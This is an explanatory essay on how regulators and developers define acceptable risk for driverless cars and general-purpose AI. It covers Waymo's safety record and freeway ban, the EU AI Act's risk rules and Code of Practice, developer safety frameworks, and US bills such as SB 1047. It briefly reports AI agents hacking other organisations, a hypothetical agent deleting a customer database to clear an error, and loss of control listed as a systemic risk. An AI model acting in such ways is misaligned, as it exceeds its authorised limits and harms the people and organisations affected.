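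A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that such people drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then

*0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45*

times the rate of the careful drivers. A car that only matched the average would crash 45% more often than a sober, attentive person.

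The aim of making the roads safer could fail even if every car drove well. If driverless cars killed half as many people per mile but were so cheap that people travelled three times as far, total deaths would rise by half. The Act does not specify whether road safety means deaths per mile or total deaths.

### A draft statement with ten principles

The draft statement in the Department for Transport's June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would also allow a higher one. The department chose this level mainly because nobody had offered a measurable definition of anything higher, and because a stricter British rule would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay cars that could save lives.

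Under the draft's ten principles, a car should obey traffic law (including temporary restrictions at roadworks), anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, respond safely to the emergency services and stay within the limits of its design. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so a car that protected its passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk would not comply.

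"Careful and competent" is rather vague. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, that of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small for some time to give statistically significant results, and collision data would in any case arrive only after the department had authorised the car.

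The statement is not yet in effect. According to CMS, the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government expects the full system to start in the second half of 2027. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that MPs debated the subject on 25 November, when the statement was still a draft. Both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The Institute of the Motor Industry complains that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate these cars, though a badly fitted sensor could make a car drive unsafely.

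### Absence of unreasonable risk

Car engineers usually describe their goal as "absence of unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in a car's electronics, which defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in its context. That definition is close to Guide 51's definition of safety and just as open to interpretation.

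The planned UN regulation would require a manufacturer to show that its system is free from unreasonable risk, using a safety case, an evaluation of its test methods and a system for managing safety after release. The system would also have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In the Department for Transport's summary of responses to an earlier call for evidence, some respondents thought "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply, or possibly in conflict with the Act's "acceptably safe". Others objected to the human comparison because it would require so much data before release. They suggested checking first whether the company had followed good engineering practice, which is much the same as HSE's approach to new technology.

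The robotaxi company Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its software is ready for the road, and describes its crash statistics as "retrospective validation". In a 2023 paper on how they determine the absence of unreasonable risk, Waymo's engineers divided hazards into those from the car's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. The company gathers evidence on each from sources such as simulation and road tests, then judges whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Waymo is therefore the first to judge its own product, though in California it also needs a state permit.

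### Why 275 million miles were not enough to settle it

Waymo could not have relied on crash statistics before release, because deaths are so rare per mile. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is *e*^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as people, we need enough miles to bring that chance down to 5% at the human rate:

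*n = ln 20 ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles*.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. On roads where human drivers killed half as many people per mile, both distances would double. In principle, the count should start again after every major software update, because the new version has no driving record.

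By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. This does not complete the RAND test, partly because Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries and cover many versions of the software. But injuries are common enough to measure well. Average human drivers on comparable roads have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with no such crashes would need to drive only about 800,000 miles to show that it was better.

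The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first two rows are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

| Type of crash | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
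| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

### How Waymo built the comparison

Waymo took data on its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It counted all crashes, regardless of fault. To make the two sets of data comparable, it included only passenger vehicles on the types of road where its cars drove, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drove most.

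Waymo also had to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes do not reach the police, so Waymo raised the injury crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, and Waymo would still look much safer than the average driver.

The comparison is with average drivers, so it does not directly show whether Waymo meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. If careful and competent drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate is still 64% lower than theirs. If they have only a fifth as many, its rate is only about 11% lower, which could be due to chance. The second assumption seems too generous to human drivers, because even careful ones get hit by other people, as Waymo's cars do. *Rise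 of the machines* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

The IIHS study also provides an independent check on Waymo's results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. That figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (Carrier Management, 2026).

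The studies agree less about individual cities, so the ranking of cities is much less well established than the overall advantage. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix, while Waymo's injury figures show a larger advantage in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The two analyses counted different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes are reportable may explain the low San Francisco figure.

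Critics have also pointed to what the comparisons leave out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that interstates and freeways, which IIHS did not cover, account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which can lower their injury figures because a collision has fewer people to injure, but this cannot explain why Waymo's cars injured so few pedestrians.

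Streetsblog complains that human drivers are far too low a standard. Several respondents to the British call for evidence agreed, because the public expects much more of railways and airlines, where regulators may set numerical limits on failures. They have a point about the long run, but if a stricter standard keeps cars that are already safer than most drivers off the road, people will go on travelling with those less safe drivers.

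### Three cars in a construction zone

In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the company's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the new incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed.

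Waymo replied that the construction incident had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

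Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so the DMV was not contradicting it. Even an excellent average crash record on freeways might not have been enough. A careful driver can make a mistake in heavy traffic, but would hardly ever drive in among road workers and their machines. Waymo's cars share software, so one car's mistake is likely to recur wherever another meets similar conditions. The people at most risk were workers who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi. An earlier correction had also failed, so the DMV had good reason to doubt the next one.

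If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are on city streets, the ban will also cause injuries by sending their passengers back to human drivers. Waymo's public comparison cannot show whether they are that much safer on freeways. The DMV in effect put the burden of proof on Waymo.

Under Britain's draft principles, both incidents would count against the car even without a crash, because it should obey restrictions at roadworks and respond safely to officials. There is good reason to judge a car's behaviour in particular situations as well as its averages, because an average can hide a dangerous habit in situations the car rarely meets.

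### Which uses of general-purpose AI have a human comparator

Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers because a driverless car has one task, the company can count the miles it drives, and police records give a fairly good estimate of how often human drivers crash. Some uses of general-purpose AI come close to meeting these conditions.

Customer service is probably the closest parallel to driving. A company can give the same enquiries to its staff and to a chatbot, then count how often each promises a refund that the customer is not owed. Most mistakes cost the company little, and customers complain about many of them, so the company finds out.

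Coding also has a natural comparator, the human programmer. The 2026 AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that Ramakrishnan quotes, found that models had risen from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on one coding benchmark in a single year. Such a benchmark measures whether a model can do the work. To judge safety, an employer would also need to count security flaws and data losses per thousand software changes, then look for the equivalent of the construction zone. For example, an agent might write fewer bugs than a programmer but, once in 10,000 tasks, delete a customer's database to clear an error message.

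Medical advice is a harder case because it is not obvious whom to compare the model with. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases, a family doctor in 1% and people who search the web in 5%. The chatbot lowers the risk for someone who would otherwise have searched the web, but raises it for someone who would otherwise have seen the doctor. The right comparison depends on what each user would have done without the chatbot, which the developer usually does not know.

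Harm from medical advice is also difficult to count. Police often attend a serious crash, but nobody files a report when a patient follows bad advice and gets worse a month later. Researchers can compare the accuracy of doctors and a model on the same written cases, but real users may leave out the symptom that matters, and a doctor who sees them in person can examine them or ask follow-up questions.

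For some abilities, there is no useful human failure rate to compare a model against. A careful virologist will refuse to tell a stranger how to make a virus more contagious. A developer can infer from this how the model should behave in one conversation, but not how often it may fail, because no virologist receives the same request a million times from people who keep changing their story. There is also no human baseline for abilities that no person has.

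California could keep Waymo off freeways while allowing it on city streets because the company can control where its cars go. A regulator could similarly let a chatbot answer customer questions but not advise on doses until the developer had evidence about that use. This would work only for a closed model, and only as far as the developer could separate one use from another.

### The reasonable person as a standard for AI

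*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposes that AI researchers train and test models against the reasonable person, the standard that American juries already apply in negligence cases. This comparison does not need a human failure rate. Like the careful and competent driver, the reasonable person is better than average and would not text while driving, though the average person may occasionally do so.

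Rane argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, and that researchers should ask whether a person could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage. The freeway ban fits this argument because other drivers know roughly what a tired motorist may do and can leave more room, but road workers do not expect three cars to come through a closure.

The standard also does not require a court to decide what a model intended. Rane cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up. In Rane's reading, it did not matter why the chatbot made the information up, because a customer could reasonably believe it. A court can apply that test without understanding the model's weights.

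The reasonable person standard is less helpful when a model's abilities differ greatly from a person's. Suppose a pedestrian steps out of the dark in front of a driverless car, too late for any human driver to stop. The car's sensors detect the pedestrian in time, but its software does not respond. The car has driven reasonably by human standards, even though a better design would have saved the pedestrian's life. A general-purpose model raises a further problem, because doctors are legally held to a higher standard than friends, and the same model may act as both in one conversation.

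Scale can also make an answer less reasonable. A locksmith who explains to one stranger how to open a jammed lock has probably done nothing wrong. A model that gives the same explanation to everyone who asks will give it to some burglars, so the developer has to judge the answer as a policy. The policy may still be sensible, since most people who ask are locked out of their own homes, but deciding that requires weighing the benefits against the harm, as in a design-defect case.

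Even the best model will sometimes behave unreasonably. When a person does so, a court can make them pay for the harm. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release must decide how many unreasonable acts to accept per million conversations, and the reasonable person standard doesn't specify a number.

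## The EU AI Act and who decides that residual risk is acceptable

The European Union's AI Act does not specify a number either. Its high-risk category includes AI systems that help employers choose staff, banks assess credit and police forces enforce the law. Under article 9, a company that makes such a system must reduce the system's risks and ensure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". This wording doesn't specify who makes the judgment, but it will usually be the company, because most makers of high-risk systems certify their own products.

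### From "possible" to "technically feasible"

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, wanted to cover only risks "most likely to occur", and only those that a company could "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. The European Parliament proposed more extensive changes in June 2023. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's version to the other two. The table compares the Commission's and Parliament's wording with the enacted text, taken mainly from the European Commission's *Article 9*.

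| | Commission's draft (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Enacted Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risk | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| The risk that remains | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Who else has a say | Nobody named | "when relevant, experts and external stakeholders" | Nobody named |
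| Limit on the effort | None stated | "appropriate and proportionate implementation" | "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures" |

Read literally, "technically feasible" imposes almost the same duty as "possible". Suppose a company sells software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should see first. The company could make the software flag contradictory symptoms, which would cost €100,000 a year and prevent €1 million of harm. It could test the software on additional rare illnesses, which would cost €1 million and prevent €500,000 of harm. It could also run fifty separately trained models on every patient, which would cost €20 million and prevent another €200,000 of harm.

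An ordinary cost-benefit comparison requires only the first safeguard. ALARP, with a disproportion factor of 10, requires the first two, because the second costs twice what it saves and the third costs a hundred times what it saves. "As far as possible" requires all three, and so does "as far as technically feasible", because engineers know how to implement them all. Few hospitals could afford the software with all three safeguards.

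Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised this problem and thought Parliament's phrase was workable only if courts read it together with the other amendments about reasonableness. Some of those amendments did not survive, but the enacted Act still leaves room to consider cost. Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate balance", and article 9(3) adopts the Council's restriction to risks that a company may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. A later paper, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, also uses ALARP to interpret acceptable residual risk. A court would therefore probably let the company leave out the fifty models.

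As a side effect of the Council's restriction, article 9 seems not to cover risks that nobody can reasonably mitigate, even though such risks might justify keeping a product off the market. The article may still cover them through its requirement that the "overall residual risk" be acceptable. A court will have to decide which reading is right.

### Where medical device makers stopped

Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected to the Commission's draft partly because similar words had caused trouble for medical devices. The Commission took "as far as possible" from the EU's medical device rules but left out the definition. Under those rules, a manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, an electrosurgical unit cuts tissue with an electric current. Turning down the power reduces some risks, but below a certain level the unit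 no longer works. Under the definition, the manufacturer doesn't have to reduce the power that far.

Cost was more contentious. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, used to treat "as far as possible" much like ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition clarified that manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

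The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale. A manufacturer can nearly always run another trial or add another alarm. If cost can never be a reason to stop, the certifier needs another reason, and the rule did not include one.

Some consultants told clients who wanted to consider the economic impact of a risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". Fraser and Bello y Villarino regard this as advice to conceal the analysis. If they are right, a rule meant to keep cost out of safety decisions would only keep it out of the file that the certifier reads. It would be better to disclose the trade-off so that an inspector can criticise it.

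The evidence for concealment is weak, however. Fraser and Bello y Villarino support the quotation with one trade magazine article from 2020, which doesn't show how many companies followed the advice. A company could also keep business risks in a separate file without meaning to hide anything. The certifiers' complaint is stronger evidence, because they had to apply the rule. Neither source shows that devices became more dangerous or more expensive.

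### "State of the art" as a stopping point

In practice, instead of citing cost, a device manufacturer can now support its claim to have reduced risks as far as possible by showing that its measures are "state of the art". The Commission's draft AI Act contained the same phrase, and the enacted Act applies it to all the main requirements for high-risk systems.

In its draft request for AI standards, the Commission defined the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings and not necessarily including experimental research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found this definition nearly circular because it does not settle whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. It is also unclear whether a company must take the strongest precaution that current technology allows. For medical devices, "state of the art"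 seems to mean something closer to current good practice.

A stopping point that depends on industry practice can become stricter or looser. In 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept from AI, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that Google may previously have been too cautious. But its reason for changing was commercial, and a smaller company that looked to Google for the state of the art would have lowered its own standard too. HSE avoids this problem by deciding for itself which industry practices are good enough.

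### Whether companies can be trusted with the scales

The best argument for the Commission's original wording is that a company allowed to weigh costs will resolve doubts in its own favour. It must judge the risk before anyone has used the system, when the doubts are greatest, and it keeps the money it saves. Even judges, who have no stake in the outcome, find it hard to weigh a right against a benefit. With a blunt rule, companies at least know that the regulator will not tolerate recklessness.

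Suppose engineers think that bias in a hiring tool causes between €100,000 and €10 million of harm a year, and that correcting it would cost €800,000. Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the company can choose a low estimate and leave the bias alone. Under ALARP with a factor of 10, it has to correct the bias even on the lowest estimate, because the cost is only eight times the benefit. Giving safety extra weight therefore leaves fewer cases in which a company can avoid a correction by choosing an optimistic estimate.

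Fraser and Bello y Villarino would resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, and they suggested reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a compromise between the Commission's and Parliament's positions. They also wanted regulators to guide companies' judgements and the people affected by the systems to have a say. Technical standards bodies consist largely of industry insiders and have little experience of human rights. The people affected by a hiring tool are mainly job applicants, who don't buy the tool and so can't switch to a competitor's.

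The legislators accepted only some of this. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which could give companies examples of acceptable and unacceptable residual risk. But the risk-reduction clause no longer includes Parliament's reference to external stakeholders, so a company can make the article 9 judgement without hearing from an applicant.

Nobody has to make that judgement yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing federation.

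### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 9 covers the hiring tool, but it doesn't directly cover the general-purpose model the tool may run on. Developers of such models have separate duties, which the amendment did not postpone. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate the systemic risks, but it does not state how much risk may remain.

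The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would have to meet the obligations the chapter covers. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may comply with the Act in some other way. According to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

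A developer that signs the Code agrees to do the following:

1. Write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, explains how the developer will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and lists the safeguards that each tier requires.
2. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
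3. Test the model, work out how it could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. Compare the results with the tiers, allowing a safety margin for mistakes.
5. Go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.
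6. Send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

The report resembles a British nuclear operator's safety case. The main difference is that the operator needs permission to proceed, while the AI developer may release its model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

These rules cover open-ended capability more fully than most older safety rules do. The tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators access to it, generally including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also update its report if a new tool or more computing power materially changes what the model can do. These steps do not guarantee that the developer will find a dangerous ability, but it does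 not have to treat its first list as complete.

The Code requires developers to add an "appropriate" safety margin that accounts for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail, but it doesn't specify a size. The developer's choice of margin can therefore determine whether a model counts as having reached its next risk tier. Suppose a developer sets that tier at 60% on a test of laboratory planning, and the model scores 52%. Outside users found prompts that raised earlier models' scores by up to ten points. The developer must treat the model as having reached the tier if it adds a margin of ten points, but not if it adds five.

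CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Like Koessler and colleagues, it thinks setting the criteria beforehand offers some protection. That protection is real but limited, because a developer can still change the criteria by revising its framework, provided that it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

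### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure

Several developers had published their own frameworks before the Code existed, and they revise them often. The table compares 2025 versions on one risk, help with biological or similar weapons.

| Framework | When stronger safeguards become necessary | Stated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April) | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | None |
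| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May) | The model significantly helps someone with a basic technical background to obtain and use such a weapon | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September) | The model helps people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are based on capability. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a measure of risk because it uses expected harm, which combines probability with severity, but it does not specify how much expected harm is too much. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This gives a rough size for the loss (*L*) in the Hand formula, but not its probability (*P*).

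A capability threshold determines when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but the developer must still decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. Suppose two companies have models that can help novices make a weapon. One company's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 people who try to misuse the model, and the other's stop 90. The second company lets through ten times as many, yet both could conclude that their residual risk is acceptable.

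These frameworks did sometimes lead to caution. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied stronger safeguards as a safety margin. OpenAI's framework, however, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised not to do this if it would meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, one developer's lack of care could change what risk another considers acceptable.

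The Code requires risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" and makes risk estimates an optional addition. Developers must estimate probability and severity at an earlier step, but calling a risk "moderate" does not commit them to any frequency, so two companies could use the word for risks when one is a hundred times as likely as the other.

A developer could give a range and explain it, since a precise figure would often be spurious. If it states that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack involving its model is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the AI Office can at least question the assumptions behind the range. The word "low" alone would give the Office much less to question.

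### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models and order a developer to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

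The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

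By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing two leading models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent these requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' agents hacked other organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

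These powers help with a weakness of liability law, which is that it gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models. The Commission can demand the evidence before anyone is hurt, and it can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking the rules. A developer can still avoid finding something out, but the AI Office can run its own tests on the model.

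But testing takes staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If the office has to read hundreds of reports, it will have less time to challenge the few that matter most.

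As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the Commission had fined a developer under these powers, ordered it to restrict a model or rejected its criteria for acceptable risk. The publicly described requests concern developers' practices, such as how they secure and monitor their models. They don't show how much risk the Commission would tolerate from a developer that did all of this well.

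### Two developers with the same model

A hypothetical case can test whether the Act defines "safe". Two developers have identical models and safeguards. The first considers the risk unacceptable if the model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the second only if it can help an expert make a new one. Both write down their criteria, add a margin and test honestly. They find that the model can help the novice but not the expert, so the first developer must hold back its model, while the second may release it.

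The Code contains no figure or example that shows which developer is right. The second developer must justify its criteria by explaining how they ensure that the risk is acceptable, but the criteria were supposed to define "acceptable". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such frameworks, with example language and placeholder sections. Anyone can copy the headings, but most of the meaning depends on what the developer writes under "Risk acceptance determination".

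So for now, the rules on general-purpose models mainly require the developer to define "safe" and keep to that definition. A developer that releases a model above its own limit has broken its commitment under the Code, and the AI Office can see this without deciding what the limit should have been. But this gives developers an incentive to set limits so high that their models will never reach them.

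The Commission can still reject a limit that is too lax. The Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and a developer cannot meet that duty merely by calling its own risks acceptable. Before ordering a change, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The second developer might agree to lower its limit to the novice. If the Commission published the agreement, every other developer would know that a limit set at the expert was too high.

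This is roughly how HSE turns industry practice into a legal standard, and it would provide some of the guidance that Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted. The AI Office is well placed to do it because it can compare the frameworks of all the developers that sign the Code, while each developer sees only what its competitors publish. It could start by publishing one minimum tier for biological weapons and the evidence it expects about safeguards above that tier. People who would bear the risk without using the model should have a say in that choice, since the Code doesn't require developers to ask them.

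## American frontier AI laws and the phrase "unreasonable risk"

Legislators in California and New York tried to set the limit on risk that Europe's Code of Practice leaves to developers, and they borrowed it from negligence law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of disaster, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York enacted a similar ban in its RAISE Act in December 2025 and removed it three months later, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both states now require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, California under a 2025 law, SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the proposed AI LEAD Act, would instead let people sue over AI as a defective product.

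| Text | Harm it covers | When the risk is too high | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | When it is "unreasonable" | The developer, with a yearly outside audit, then a court | Court orders; fines of up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | When it is "unreasonable" | The developer, with a yearly outside audit, then a court | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million |
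| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | When it exceeds the developer's own thresholds | The developer; a court can decide whether it kept to its plan | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Harm to a single person or business | When a feasible safer design was left out, or the design is "manifestly unreasonable" | A court, after someone sues | Damages and court orders |

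### What SB 1047 prohibited

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The harm could come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity would also have counted, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

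The bill set one standard for the developer's conduct and another for the model. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and it could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable such harm. A developer that tested carefully but missed a dangerous ability might have met the first standard and still broken the second.

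SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable risk". It listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which were "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A court could therefore have held a careless developer to the practice of more careful ones, much as Hand did with the tugs that had no working radio.

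A senior officer of the company would also have had to sign a yearly statement assessing the residual risk, meaning the risk that the safety plan would be insufficient even if the company complied with it. The state's attorney general could have challenged that assessment. A developer could have been fined only for a violation that caused injury or damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation.

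### Whether anyone can obey the word "unreasonable"

Before legislators changed the phrase to "reasonable care", California's AI safety bill asked developers only for "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from full certainty. Opponents often claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of their model could cause a catastrophe. Such proof would be "virtually impossible", as researchers at Caltech put it, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*.

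There is a better version of the objection. A developer that wants to obey the law needs to know how much risk is unreasonable, and honest people can reach very different answers. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to the public and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. If we value a life at $10 million, the expected loss each year is

*0.0001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $1 billion*.

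A simple comparison of benefits and risks would allow the release, as it would at any yearly chance below 1 in 500, where the expected loss reaches $20 billion. But HSE's criterion for major accidents, extrapolated to a million deaths, would allow a chance of only 1 in 100 million. "Unreasonable" could mean either limit, and they differ by a factor of 200,000.

The usual reply is that the law already requires developers to avoid unreasonable risk. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, points out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and does not require anyone to prevent all harm. Surgeons and chemical companies have the same duty, also without a numerical limit. SB 1047 would have given developers more guidance than California's standard jury instruction does, because it listed the four considerations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes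 an early version that would also have created a state office to issue guidance "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks". That office could have recognised good practice in AI, as HSE does elsewhere.

I find this reply convincing for the duty of care but less so for the ban on release.

A court applying the ban would have had to weigh everything the model did, not just one missing precaution. A negligence claim also requires an injury, but California's attorney general could have sued before one occurred, with only competing estimates of what might happen. Acting before a mass-casualty attack makes sense, but the common law has few precedents for deciding such a case.

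### From a safe model to a published plan

New York's RAISE Act originally forbade large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which removed the ban and the yearly audit and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes Michael Atleson, a lawyer, who called the original duties to implement safeguards "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

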